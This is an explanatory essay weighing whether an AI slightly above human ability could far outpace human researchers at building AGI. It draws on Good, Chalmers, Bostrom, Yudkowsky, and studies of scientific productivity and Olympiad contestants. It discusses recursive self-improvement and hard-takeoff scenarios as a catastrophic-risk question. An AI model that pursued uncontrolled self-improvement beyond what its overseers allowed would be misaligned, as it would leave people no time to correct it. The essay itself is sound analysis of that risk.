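# Could a smarter-than-human AI be far better than human researchers at building AGI?

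## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies and many university groups are trying to build one. The research combines mathematics, software engineering and a lot of trial and error on expensive computers. Only a small fraction of people can contribute to it, and even they find it hard. One argument is that if this work is near the limit of human ability, a machine only somewhat more able than the best humans might do it far better, and might solve problems that no number of human researchers would ever solve.

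A smarter-than-human AI is one whose general problem-solving ability exceeds that of the best humans, whether by a little or a lot. Such a system would already count as AGI, so "building AGI" must include building its successors. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, at an increasing pace. The question matters for catastrophic risk because the answer affects how much warning people would have between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, uses "soft takeoff" for a transition that takes years and "hard takeoff" for one that takes a very short time.

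The phrase "at least as well as skilled humans" does not specify cost. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any price from one that matches a human at a human's price. The argument here is about ability, so the first sense is enough, though an AGI that cost as much to run as a thousand salaries would change research much more slowly than one that cost a single salary.

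### The argument in four steps

1. AGI research lies near the upper limit of human ability.
2. Near such a limit, a small gain in ability brings a large gain in results.
3. AI can pass the human limit.
4. So a system slightly above that limit might be far better than human researchers at building AGI.

The claim that AGI research lies near the human limit is empirical. It concerns how many people try, how many succeed and how unequal their results are. Vinge (1993) made an early and more general version of the claim in *Technological Singularity*. He observed that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already taken over the drudgery, and that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He gave no figures, and a small number of contributors is by itself weak evidence that the work is near the human limit,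 since a lack of training, money or access to computers also keeps people out.

The claim that small gains in ability can produce large results is empirical within the human range, the span of ability at a task from ordinary people to the best human, but an extrapolation above it. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, describes a mechanism that might support the extrapolation. Any complex project breaks down into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. The factors multiply with each further layer, so a 20 per cent advantage at each of ten layers becomes an overall advantage of about six times.

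Compounding of this kind explains how a better worker gets faster, but not how a task could go from impossible to easy. The essay uses an old puzzle to explain that. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One solver notices that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Another works out that the first leg is 12 miles and each later leg is a fifth as long as the one before, and then has to sum an infinite series. If he doesn't know how to do that, he may get no answer at all. The puzzle illustrates a threshold, a level of ability below which people almost never complete a task and above which success rises steeply. If important problems in AI research have thresholds just above the best humans, a slightly better system would solve many of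 them. But nobody can tell from the range of human ability whether the thresholds are there.

The essay gives a wide range for a smarter-than-human system's advantage at AI research. The advantage might be threefold if progress consists mostly of small successes that each need a lot of routine work first, or a thousandfold if humans keep overlooking breakthroughs that the existing data would already support.

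The claim that AI can pass the human limit in general ability is again an extrapolation, but a better supported one. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, argues that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to think the design is close to the best possible. A computer can fill a warehouse, while a human brain has to fit in a skull that can pass through a birth canal. Signals in a computer can also travel millions of times faster than in a brain, and an AI's owners can copy and edit it. But most of these advantages would make AI minds faster or more numerous, which is not enough to support the argument's conclusion.

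By contrast, *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises the possibility that the number of things to consider in a complex problem grows so quickly that returns to intelligence level off, and that humans are already near that point. It concludes that it is too soon to tell.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, an intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

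The argument has an unstated step, because a machine that is better than humans at designing machines can't necessarily design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies this step in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that humans designed the first smarter-than-human machine, and that this machine can design a more intelligent machine than any humans can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself.

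The word "far" is harder to justify. Good defines his machine as far better than everyone at everything, including machine design, so his argument assumes its success at machine design. The argument doesn't cover a machine that is five per cent better than the best human. Chalmers's extra step does, but it shows only that a slightly better designer could design something slightly better than itself. It doesn't rule out that the improvement would be tiny and take decades.

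In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one to match a human baby for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a further small percentage increase in cost. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it.

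This version covers a machine only slightly above the best humans. But it asserts "unquestionably" without explaining why a mechanical Newton should manage what first-rate scientists had not. Good, who guessed that all this would happen by 1978, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below that of gifted humans, though he thought the odds were against it. An editor's note printed with the essay suggests that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make noticeable progress. If AGI research above the human level were such a problem, a machine slightly better than humans would do little to advance it.

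### Chalmers's proportionality assumption

Chalmers replaces "far" with an explicit assumption, the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first smarter-than-human system, AI₁, exceeds its creator, AI₀, in intelligence by δ, then by this assumption AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and, by mathematical induction, to each later system, until the systems are as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument holds only "absent defeaters", his term for disasters, shortages of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to go on.

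If δ is a ratio, the gains compound. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gains stay large from one generation to the next, and Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it. The assumption of sustained gains could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

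The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definitions already require a gain of at least δ at every step. That answers the logical objection, but whether real designers would achieve the required gain is an empirical question, and Chalmers offers rather little support on it. His main example is Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad rightly says that this support is brief. The example also mixes ability with training and occupation, since an average person has usually never tried to design a computer. According to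 the same summary, transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but Thorstad argues that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. That comparison concerns the returns to hardware, though, and a better designer might improve the software instead.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it supports a weaker conclusion than the four-step argument draws. It says that a system 10 per cent better than the best humans can produce a successor about 10 per cent better than itself, so a large gain takes dozens of rounds. For a single system slightly above human level to be *far* better at building AGI, results have to rise much more steeply than ability. This is the claim about small gains near a limit, and the proportionality thesis can't replace it. Chalmers leans towards the steeper view, expecting that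 10 per cent gains would, if anything, lead to intellectual breakthroughs and so to next-generation gains well above 10 per cent. The Turing example, taken at face value, supports the same view.

Some readers doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument for any self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability. He writes G′ for the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. The explosion then requires that G′ exceed G at the start and keep growing in proportion as G grows. This version is more useful for the question of AI research, since a system could be excellent at designing AI and mediocre at much else.

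### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

"Far better at research" can mean several things, and Bostrom's book names three of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but need not be faster than humans at the tasks they can do.

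Suppose a researcher must find out why a new training method works on small AI models but fails on large ones. If her mind ran a hundred times faster, she could do a year of reading, coding and analysis in under four days, but the computers would run tests on large models no faster than before. If she instead had a thousand equally able colleagues, each could investigate a different suspected cause at the same time. That helps only if the work can be divided and someone suspects the real cause. A better mind might see from the existing results that all the suspected causes are symptoms of something nobody had thought to measure.

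Vinge made much the same distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from the equivalent of a thousand years of life. The example illustrates the difference, but it assumes that the gap between humans and their successors resembles the gap between dogs and humans. A system slightly better than the best researcher would be much closer to human ability than that.

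Speed can also substitute for insight more often than the example of the dog suggests. According to one story, the mathematician John von Neumann solved the puzzle of the fly at once, and the disappointed questioner assumed he knew the trick, but he had summed the series instead. Definitions of intelligence also differ on whether speed counts. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, whereas Muehlhauser (2012) measures intelligence by what an agent achieves relative to the resources it uses, including computing time, so a mind that gets the same result with fewer resources counts as more intelligent.

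Chalmers points out that computing speed could also grow at an accelerating rate without any gain in intelligence, which he calls a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The total never passes four years, though physical limits would stop the process at some point.

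Dictionary definitions are little help in telling a better mind from a faster or more numerous one. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining "qualitatively". A more useful test is whether enough human researchers, with enough time, could have done what the machine did. The machine's advantage is qualitative if they could not, and otherwise it is quantitative, a matter of speed, cost or number of copies.

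"Enough" has to mean a realistic amount. With unlimited time, people could try every possible program one by one, so no achievement would count as qualitative. The test also has to exclude building a smarter machine first and letting it do the work. Bostrom argues that each of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so allowing this would remove the distinction.

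The resulting standard is strict. *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a feeling among physicists that general relativity might have come much later without Einstein. Even so, his advantage over his colleagues was quantitative unless they would have needed an unrealistically long time to find the theory. Nor does a machine meet the standard just by solving in a week a problem that specialists had failed to solve for thirty years, because they might have solved it after another ten.

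### The argument from no precedent

The main rival argument is that no known mind, whether an ape's, a human's or that of humanity working together, has ever designed a mind smarter than itself. A smarter-than-human AI would be another mind, so by this reasoning we have no reason to expect it to design a better one.

The best-known version of this reasoning is in a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. In Chalmers's notation, Chollet argues that G′ has never exceeded G and infers that it won't. He does not dispute the claim that AGI research is hard for humans. Chalmers had already listed a similar idea, which he called "failure of takeoff", among his obstacles. On that idea, more intelligent systems are possible, but human intelligence is not at a point where anyone can create them.

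Chalmers's answer depends on how people first build human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if the people who use it can easily improve it to get a more intelligent result. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because after a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain into software is a harder case, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects that such copies would help people find an extendible method, but he offers no precedent for that either.

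## Since 1926: evidence that a few researchers produce most of the results

The first two steps of the argument, about the limit of human ability and the gains possible near it, are claims about people. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences, where people have spent a century measuring how unequal researchers' output is and, more recently, whether early ability predicts it.

### Papers per scientist

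In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the contributions of individual scientists. For chemistry he used 6,891 senior authors from *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of published papers, for 1907 to 1916. For physics he used a set of historical tables. As Coile reports in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1977), Lotka found that the number of people with *n* contributions was about 1/*n*² of the number with one. So for every hundred people with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. About 60 per cent of contributors had just one.

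That rule implies that, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6 per cent of authors with ten or more write about 45 per cent of all papers, while the 61 per cent with a single paper write 19 per cent. Lotka's data leave out everyone who tried to do research and published nothing.

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, included those people in 1957 when he collected figures on the staff of research laboratories and university departments. He found that output followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The physicist Clarence Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, used Shockley's data to describe a typical laboratory, where more than a third of the professional staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the papers. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person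 who publishes a lot*, an essay by an ecologist, Shockley noticed that the best researcher might earn 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much. He concluded that a laboratory should hire the most productive people even at much higher salaries.

These counts establish that output is very unequal. They don't establish why, and they treat a trivial paper and a great one alike.

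### How small advantages multiply

Shockley's explanation was that a researcher must do eight things to publish a paper: think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist through the journal's demands for changes. Her rate of publishing is then proportional to the product of her chances of doing each one. Multiplying many independent factors produces a log-normal distribution, just as adding them produces a bell curve.

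In Shockley's example, someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of the eight skills publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much. The arithmetic is right, but a 50 per cent lead in eight different skills is a large advantage. Someone 5 per cent better at each would publish only about 1.5 times as much, and someone 50 per cent better at just three of them about 3.4 times as much. Submitting the paper and persisting with it also depend more on temperament than on intelligence, so a machine might do both easily without being smarter than a human.

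The effect is larger when success is all or nothing. Suppose a result needs ten steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. A researcher who succeeds at each step half the time gets the result 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1 per cent. One who succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time gets it 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 10.7 per cent, which is 110 times as often. On a single-step task, the better researcher would succeed only 1.6 times as often. A researcher with a 20 per cent chance at each step would get the ten-step result about once in ten million attempts. So a smooth improvement in ability at each step can look like a threshold for the whole project.

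Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a smarter-than-human system could make enormous gains over the best humans on problems that people nearly always fail to solve, but only small gains on problems that they usually solve. If the best humans have a 50 per cent chance of success at each step of a ten-step project, a perfect system would succeed about a thousand times as often. If they have a 95 per cent chance at each step, they already finish 60 per cent of such projects, and even a perfect system could do only 1.7 times better.

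The 110-fold advantage also depends on researchers being unable to repair a failed step. If both researchers notice each failure at once and try that step again, the weaker one needs 20 tries on average to complete all ten steps and the stronger one 12.5, so the advantage shrinks back to 1.6 times. Research contains both repairable failures, such as a program crash that takes an afternoon to fix, and unnoticed ones, such as a wrong assumption that can waste two years. The model also takes the chance of success at each step as given, so we can't tell from it whether a researcher would have to be slightly or vastly more able to get from 50 per cent to 80.

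### Ability measured in childhood

A count of papers can't separate ability from the advantages that success brings. One way to address this is to test people before their careers begin and then track what they achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that four of the groups took the SAT, a college admissions test meant for much older students, at about age 12 or 13. The test was deliberately difficult so that it could distinguish among exceptional children.

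David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, the psychologists who run the study, divided more than 2,300 participants whose scores put them in the top 1 per cent of ability into quarters by their scores at 13 (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021). More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published a refereed scientific paper or secured a patent. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which under 2 per cent earn a doctorate, under 1 per cent publish such a paper and about 1 per cent hold a patent.

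Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) reported this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. They sorted 1,586 participants by highest degree to check whether high scorers did better only because they went to better universities and stayed longer. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls for 20 years and also found that differences within the top 1 per cent predicted later achievement.

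These results count against what psychologists call the threshold hypothesis, the idea that extra ability stops mattering beyond a certain point. This is almost the opposite of a threshold above which success rises steeply. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* rejects the idea that extra ability stops mattering outright, but adds that a person's mix of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts which field they achieve something in, and that their interests and how they want to live also affect what they do.

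Very high ability is not enough to make someone a researcher. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported on people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By the age of 38, 44 per cent had a doctorate, though this includes degrees in medicine and law, and 11.3 per cent had a tenured academic post. Medical Xpress (2016) reported on 259 people with equally rare scores from a talent search at Duke University. At 40, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent had tenure and 9 per cent had at least one patent. If the test measured the ability to do research at the highest level, most of the people with that ability were doing something else, so the number of people who contribute to a field is a poor guide to the number who could.

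The results also show little about how steep the gains are, because most only record whether someone passed a fixed threshold, such as earning one patent or one doctorate. Someone who patents a small improvement to a valve counts the same as someone who founds an industry.

### Olympiad scores and later research

Agarwal and Gaule come closer to measuring steepness in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020). They followed all 4,710 school students who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42. They matched the contestants to records of doctorates, publications, citations and honours in mathematics, and compared people who competed for the same country in the same year.

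Each additional point was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The increase was gradual, with ten extra points, nearly one standard deviation, associated with about 30 per cent more publications.

The chance of exceptional achievement rose much faster with score, in relative terms. About 0.9 per cent of contestants later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour in the field, and ten extra points raised that chance by about 1.2 percentage points. This more than doubled the average chance of becoming a Congress speaker, whereas the same ten points raised the chance of a doctorate by less than half of its average. Points on the two hardest problems also predicted later success better than points on the other four. An Olympiad gold medallist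 was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as a person with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This last figure is rough, because fewer than a dozen of the contestants won the medal.

This is the best support here for the claim that small gains in ability bring large gains in results near the limit, because the researchers measured ability first and results later. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter more for exceptional achievements than for routine research. Still, score, country and year together explain only about 14 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of publications. The Olympiad also tests a narrow skill, which is solving problems known to have a solution, in a few hours, without books or colleagues. It doesn't test how well people choose problems, which is a large part of research.

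### Einstein and the single best result

Some people think the history of science shows that output rises far more steeply with ability at the very top. In 1905, Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained the random motion of particles in a fluid, and introduced special relativity, all while working full-time in a patent office. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum essay, argues that he was only somewhat better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and following long chains of reasoning, yet solved the central problems faster than the rest of the field combined. Physicists doubted light quanta for years, even after Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed Einstein's predictions. The essay infers that an AI slightly above Einstein's level could make similarly disproportionate progress, even without redesigning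 itself.

The weak point is the word "somewhat", because nobody has a measure of Einstein's ability that is independent of his discoveries. One commenter on the essay explained the assumption behind it, which is that if human intelligence follows a bell curve, the most intelligent person is probably only slightly ahead of the next few. But the curve might not hold at the extreme, and intelligence tests might not measure what made Einstein successful. Another commenter thought he was not much better than an average physicist in raw brainpower, and that his advantage was in envisioning theories that didn't occur to others. If so, a system could be slightly better than humans at general problem-solving and still lack that ability.

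Einstein is also an example people chose because of his results. Among many physicists of similar ability, one will have had the best combination of problem, timing and luck, and his lead in results will then look like the effect of a small lead in ability. The Olympiad study avoids this bias because its sample includes the contestants who achieved nothing in mathematics.

The essay also claims that small changes to a mind's design can produce large changes in ability, since Einstein's brain did not get several times as much training as a physics professor's. A commenter suggested instead that evolution had little reason to make humans good at abstract physics, so there may have been easy improvements left for a lucky combination of genes to find. AI developers are already trying to make their systems good at abstract reasoning, and may have already made the easy improvements.

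The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a career in the field depends on its best few works rather than its average. A researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still be among the best in the world by training the best model or starting a new line of research every few years. Wei thinks one top AI researcher he knows probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview.

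If that is right, small differences in ability matter more than an average would suggest. Suppose the quality of each researcher's projects follows a bell curve, and a project counts as a breakthrough only if it is four standard deviations above the ordinary researcher's average. That happens about three times in 100,000. A researcher whose projects are better by half a standard deviation on average would produce breakthroughs about seven times as often. If the threshold were two standard deviations, she would pass it only about three times as often. A given advantage therefore matters more for rarer achievements, as it does among the Olympiad contestants. But extra attempts also help when only the best result counts, so this doesn't settle whether enough weaker researchers can replace a strong one.

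Wei's account is hard to reconcile with Shockley's. Because Shockley multiplies the eight skills together, someone who is hopeless at one of them publishes nothing, however brilliant they are at the others. For Wei, exceptional ability at one thing outweighs incompetence at the rest. They differ partly because Shockley counted all papers and Wei is interested only in the best. The rest of the difference is probably due to collaboration, since a person who can't write can work with one who can. An AI system with uneven abilities would fail at its weakest step if it worked alone, but if human colleagues covered that step, one superhuman strength might be enough.

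### Fame, luck and position

All of these curves could arise without differences in ability. The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it. A well-known scientist gets more citations for the same paper, which brings more grants and better students, which lead to more papers. An urn containing one red ball and one blue ball shows how much inequality such a process can produce. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Although the colours start equal, about half the time one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the balls. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price worked out the mathematics of cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely, and showed that an inverse-square law, the pattern Lotka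 had found, is a limiting case of it.

So Lotka's and Shockley's counts can't support the argument alone. The childhood studies partly solve this problem, since a career can't cause a test score at 13. But a high score might itself bring confidence and opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with those who just missed it. A single point separates people of nearly the same ability, but it changes what they can put on a CV. Agarwal and Gaule estimated a medal's effect on later citations at about 1 per cent, with an uncertainty of roughly 20 per cent either way. This gives no sign that the medals themselves cause success, but the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a moderate effect.

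Ability and feedback can also work together. A slightly better student may win the first fellowship, which may then lead to more grants and a stronger reputation. Only part of the final gap in results would then come from ability. The part that comes from grants and reputation is no evidence that a smarter machine would get much more done with the same resources. The machine might get more resources, though, if its owners gave more computing power to whichever system had done best so far.

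Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries later produced about 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that coming from a low-income country was associated with about the same loss as scoring 12 points lower. They think weaker universities and a lack of money are likely causes, but acknowledge that contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the contest or been less interested in mathematics for its own sake. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but won 64 per cent of the gold medals. The apparent limit of human ability therefore partly reflects who has had the opportunity to develop it.

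### Why the frontier always looks hard

The most serious difficulty for the argument would remain even if ability fully explained why a few researchers produce most of the results. People solve the easy problems in a field first. The problems still open are those the best researchers have not yet solved, so current research is always close to the limit of what they can do. This would be true however able humans were. If everyone became twice as good at mathematics tomorrow, mathematicians would quickly solve the problems that had become easy and soon be struggling again.

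In high jumping, a small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in results. A jumper 2 per cent better than the world record holder would win every competition, but would clear about 2.50 metres instead of 2.45. A commenter on the Einstein essay made the same objection. He or she argued that Einstein got ahead because he was somewhat more insightful than everyone else, so his success shows how he compared with other people and very little about what intelligence can achieve in absolute terms.

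Say problems are ranked on a scale of difficulty, and the best human can solve everything up to 100. In one field the next open problems are at 101, 102, 103 and so on, while in another the next one is at 300. A system at 105 would solve five new problems in the first field and none in the second. Researchers in both fields would report that few people can contribute, progress is slow, and everything left is very hard, so finding the work hard is no evidence about which kind of field they are in. The first step of the four-step argument may well be true of AGI research, but it is true of nearly every active field, including those where a slightly better researcher would get only slightly further.

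Contributions rise steeply with ability across mathematical research as a whole, including the minor theorems, and not only on the hardest open problems. Many people can't do any of it, an average person could contribute very little, and a few people contribute a great deal. The Olympiad data also support the view that this steepness isn't just a result of how we choose the problems. But the steepness lies within the human range. The minimum ability that mathematics requires might lie there too, and ability beyond that minimum might bring more modest gains.

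The same selection of problems also favours the argument. A system that passed the human limit would be able to solve problems that no one ever had, starting with the easiest of them. Its first results might therefore come quickly, until it had used up the problems just within its reach. A new Einstein may not have this advantage. A commenter on the Einstein essay objected that if Einstein's level of ability were enough for such breakthroughs, there would have been many more since 1905, so the discoveries within reach of such a mind must be mostly gone. Another commenter doubted this, because few scientists are willing to pursue unfashionable ideas and some easy discoveries may have gone unnoticed.

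## 2008 to 2014: what the step from apes to humans says about the next step

The Olympiad scores and Einstein's papers only compare humans with one another. Proponents of the argument looked to the step from apes to humans for evidence about minds beyond the human range, because it was the only time a lineage became far more capable than its relatives.

A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the two share most of their design. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part devoted to engineering. Yet only humans have developed physics, vaccines and spacecraft. If a fairly small change in design made that much difference once, another might too.

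Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison between apes and humans in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. At the time, he thought the gap between the two was only weak evidence of a threshold. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made a much fuller case.

### Why brains grew

Yudkowsky argues that brain size alone can't explain the gap between apes and humans. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithms. This doesn't explain why brains also grew.

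His answer starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, the immune system. In a species close to evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success wherever the body uses it. If it added more in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that moved energy there. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy. Evolution can then shrink the brain and use the freed energy elsewhere, or keep the brain large and get more thinking out of it.

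Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when light bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, more efficient brains should shrink if extra thinking no longer helps an animal reproduce, or if extra neurons add little extra thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates the second case with a meal that needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. Even if the buns then took no work, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. A brain with one part that scales badly would have the same problem.

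Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made each additional bit of brain more valuable. He also infers that neither the gain in thinking from extra neurons nor the gain in offspring from better thinking was falling sharply. Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people may spend more on lighting when it becomes more efficient.

This shows the direction of the change but, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, very little about its size. It also assumes that nothing else changed how easily hominids could feed a large brain or how useful thinking was to them. If they found richer food, they could have supported larger brains even with no improvement in returns. If they began to compete mainly by outwitting each other, intelligence would have helped them have more children without necessarily making them better at anything like science.

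There are also signs that human brains stopped getting larger. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. Difficult births might explain some of this, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. If returns to intelligence levelled off around the human level, the comparison between apes and humans would count against another jump. But the returns may have levelled off only in the number of children people had; John von Neumann, for example, was brilliant but had one child.

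### Whether each improvement was harder than the last

Yudkowsky also infers from the pace of hominid evolution that improvements did not keep getting much harder. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer.

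Perhaps selection for intelligence became far stronger, so that more selection took place in less time. Yudkowsky agrees that it probably strengthened, so he doesn't claim that improvements became easier. He thinks the record fits roughly constant returns, with each unit of selection adding about as much intelligence as the last.

He argues that stronger selection can't hide steeply falling returns, because small advantages rarely spread and do so slowly. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*, and in a population of *N* the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3 per cent advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes about 875 generations. At 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If improvements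 to the brain had quickly become less useful, most would have died out and the brain would have stopped improving. He allows one exception, which is that a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring if everyone wants the cleverest mate.

The last part of Yudkowsky's argument contrasts evolution with AI. Natural selection acts on brains from outside, and its pressure doesn't increase as they get cleverer. An AI system that does AI research would use its own ability to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky concludes that if steady pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with each gain should produce accelerating ones. A system too weak to make worthwhile improvements would stall, one above that level would speed up, and few would fall in between.

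This would strongly support the argument if improving an AI were no harder, at each level, than improving a brain was for evolution. Yudkowsky thinks engineers should find it easier at every level because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because half a wheel is useless. But engineers could do better than evolution at every level and still find each improvement harder than the last.

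### The first species past the threshold

Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He said we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it.

The remark seems to rest on the idea that starting a civilisation takes some minimum ability, and that a lineage's ability rises slowly over many generations. The lineage would then be only just above the minimum when it first passes it. If civilisation follows quickly, ability has no time to rise much further, so the founders of the first civilisation will be barely able to run one.

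How far the founders of a civilisation exceed the minimum ability needed to start one depends on how fast ability grows and how long after reaching that minimum their lineage starts a civilisation. If ability rises by 1 per cent every 10,000 years, the founders are about 2 per cent above the minimum after a delay of 20,000 years and about 64 per cent above it after 500,000 years. The human delay was probably long, because people much like us lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. The founders could still have been only slightly above the minimum if ability hardly changed in that time, and the sizes of Neanderthal and modern skulls are at least consistent with that.

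Even if Bostrom is right, it follows only that a species could be smarter than we are. We still wouldn't know how much smarter, or how much more a species could do with the next small gain in ability.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the first minds able to build AGI. They should be barely able to do it, so most of them should find the work too hard to help with, and the rest should find it very hard. A slightly more able mind might then find it much easier. If AGI research does lie near the limit of human ability, this would explain why. But the argument holds only if, as before, ability grows slowly and people use it soon after they have it.

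Human brains haven't grown since AI research began, but computers, datasets, software and the body of published results have. Better tools and more knowledge have lowered the ability needed to build AGI towards the level people already had. In 1950, even the most brilliant person imaginable would probably have failed to build AGI for lack of a fast computer.

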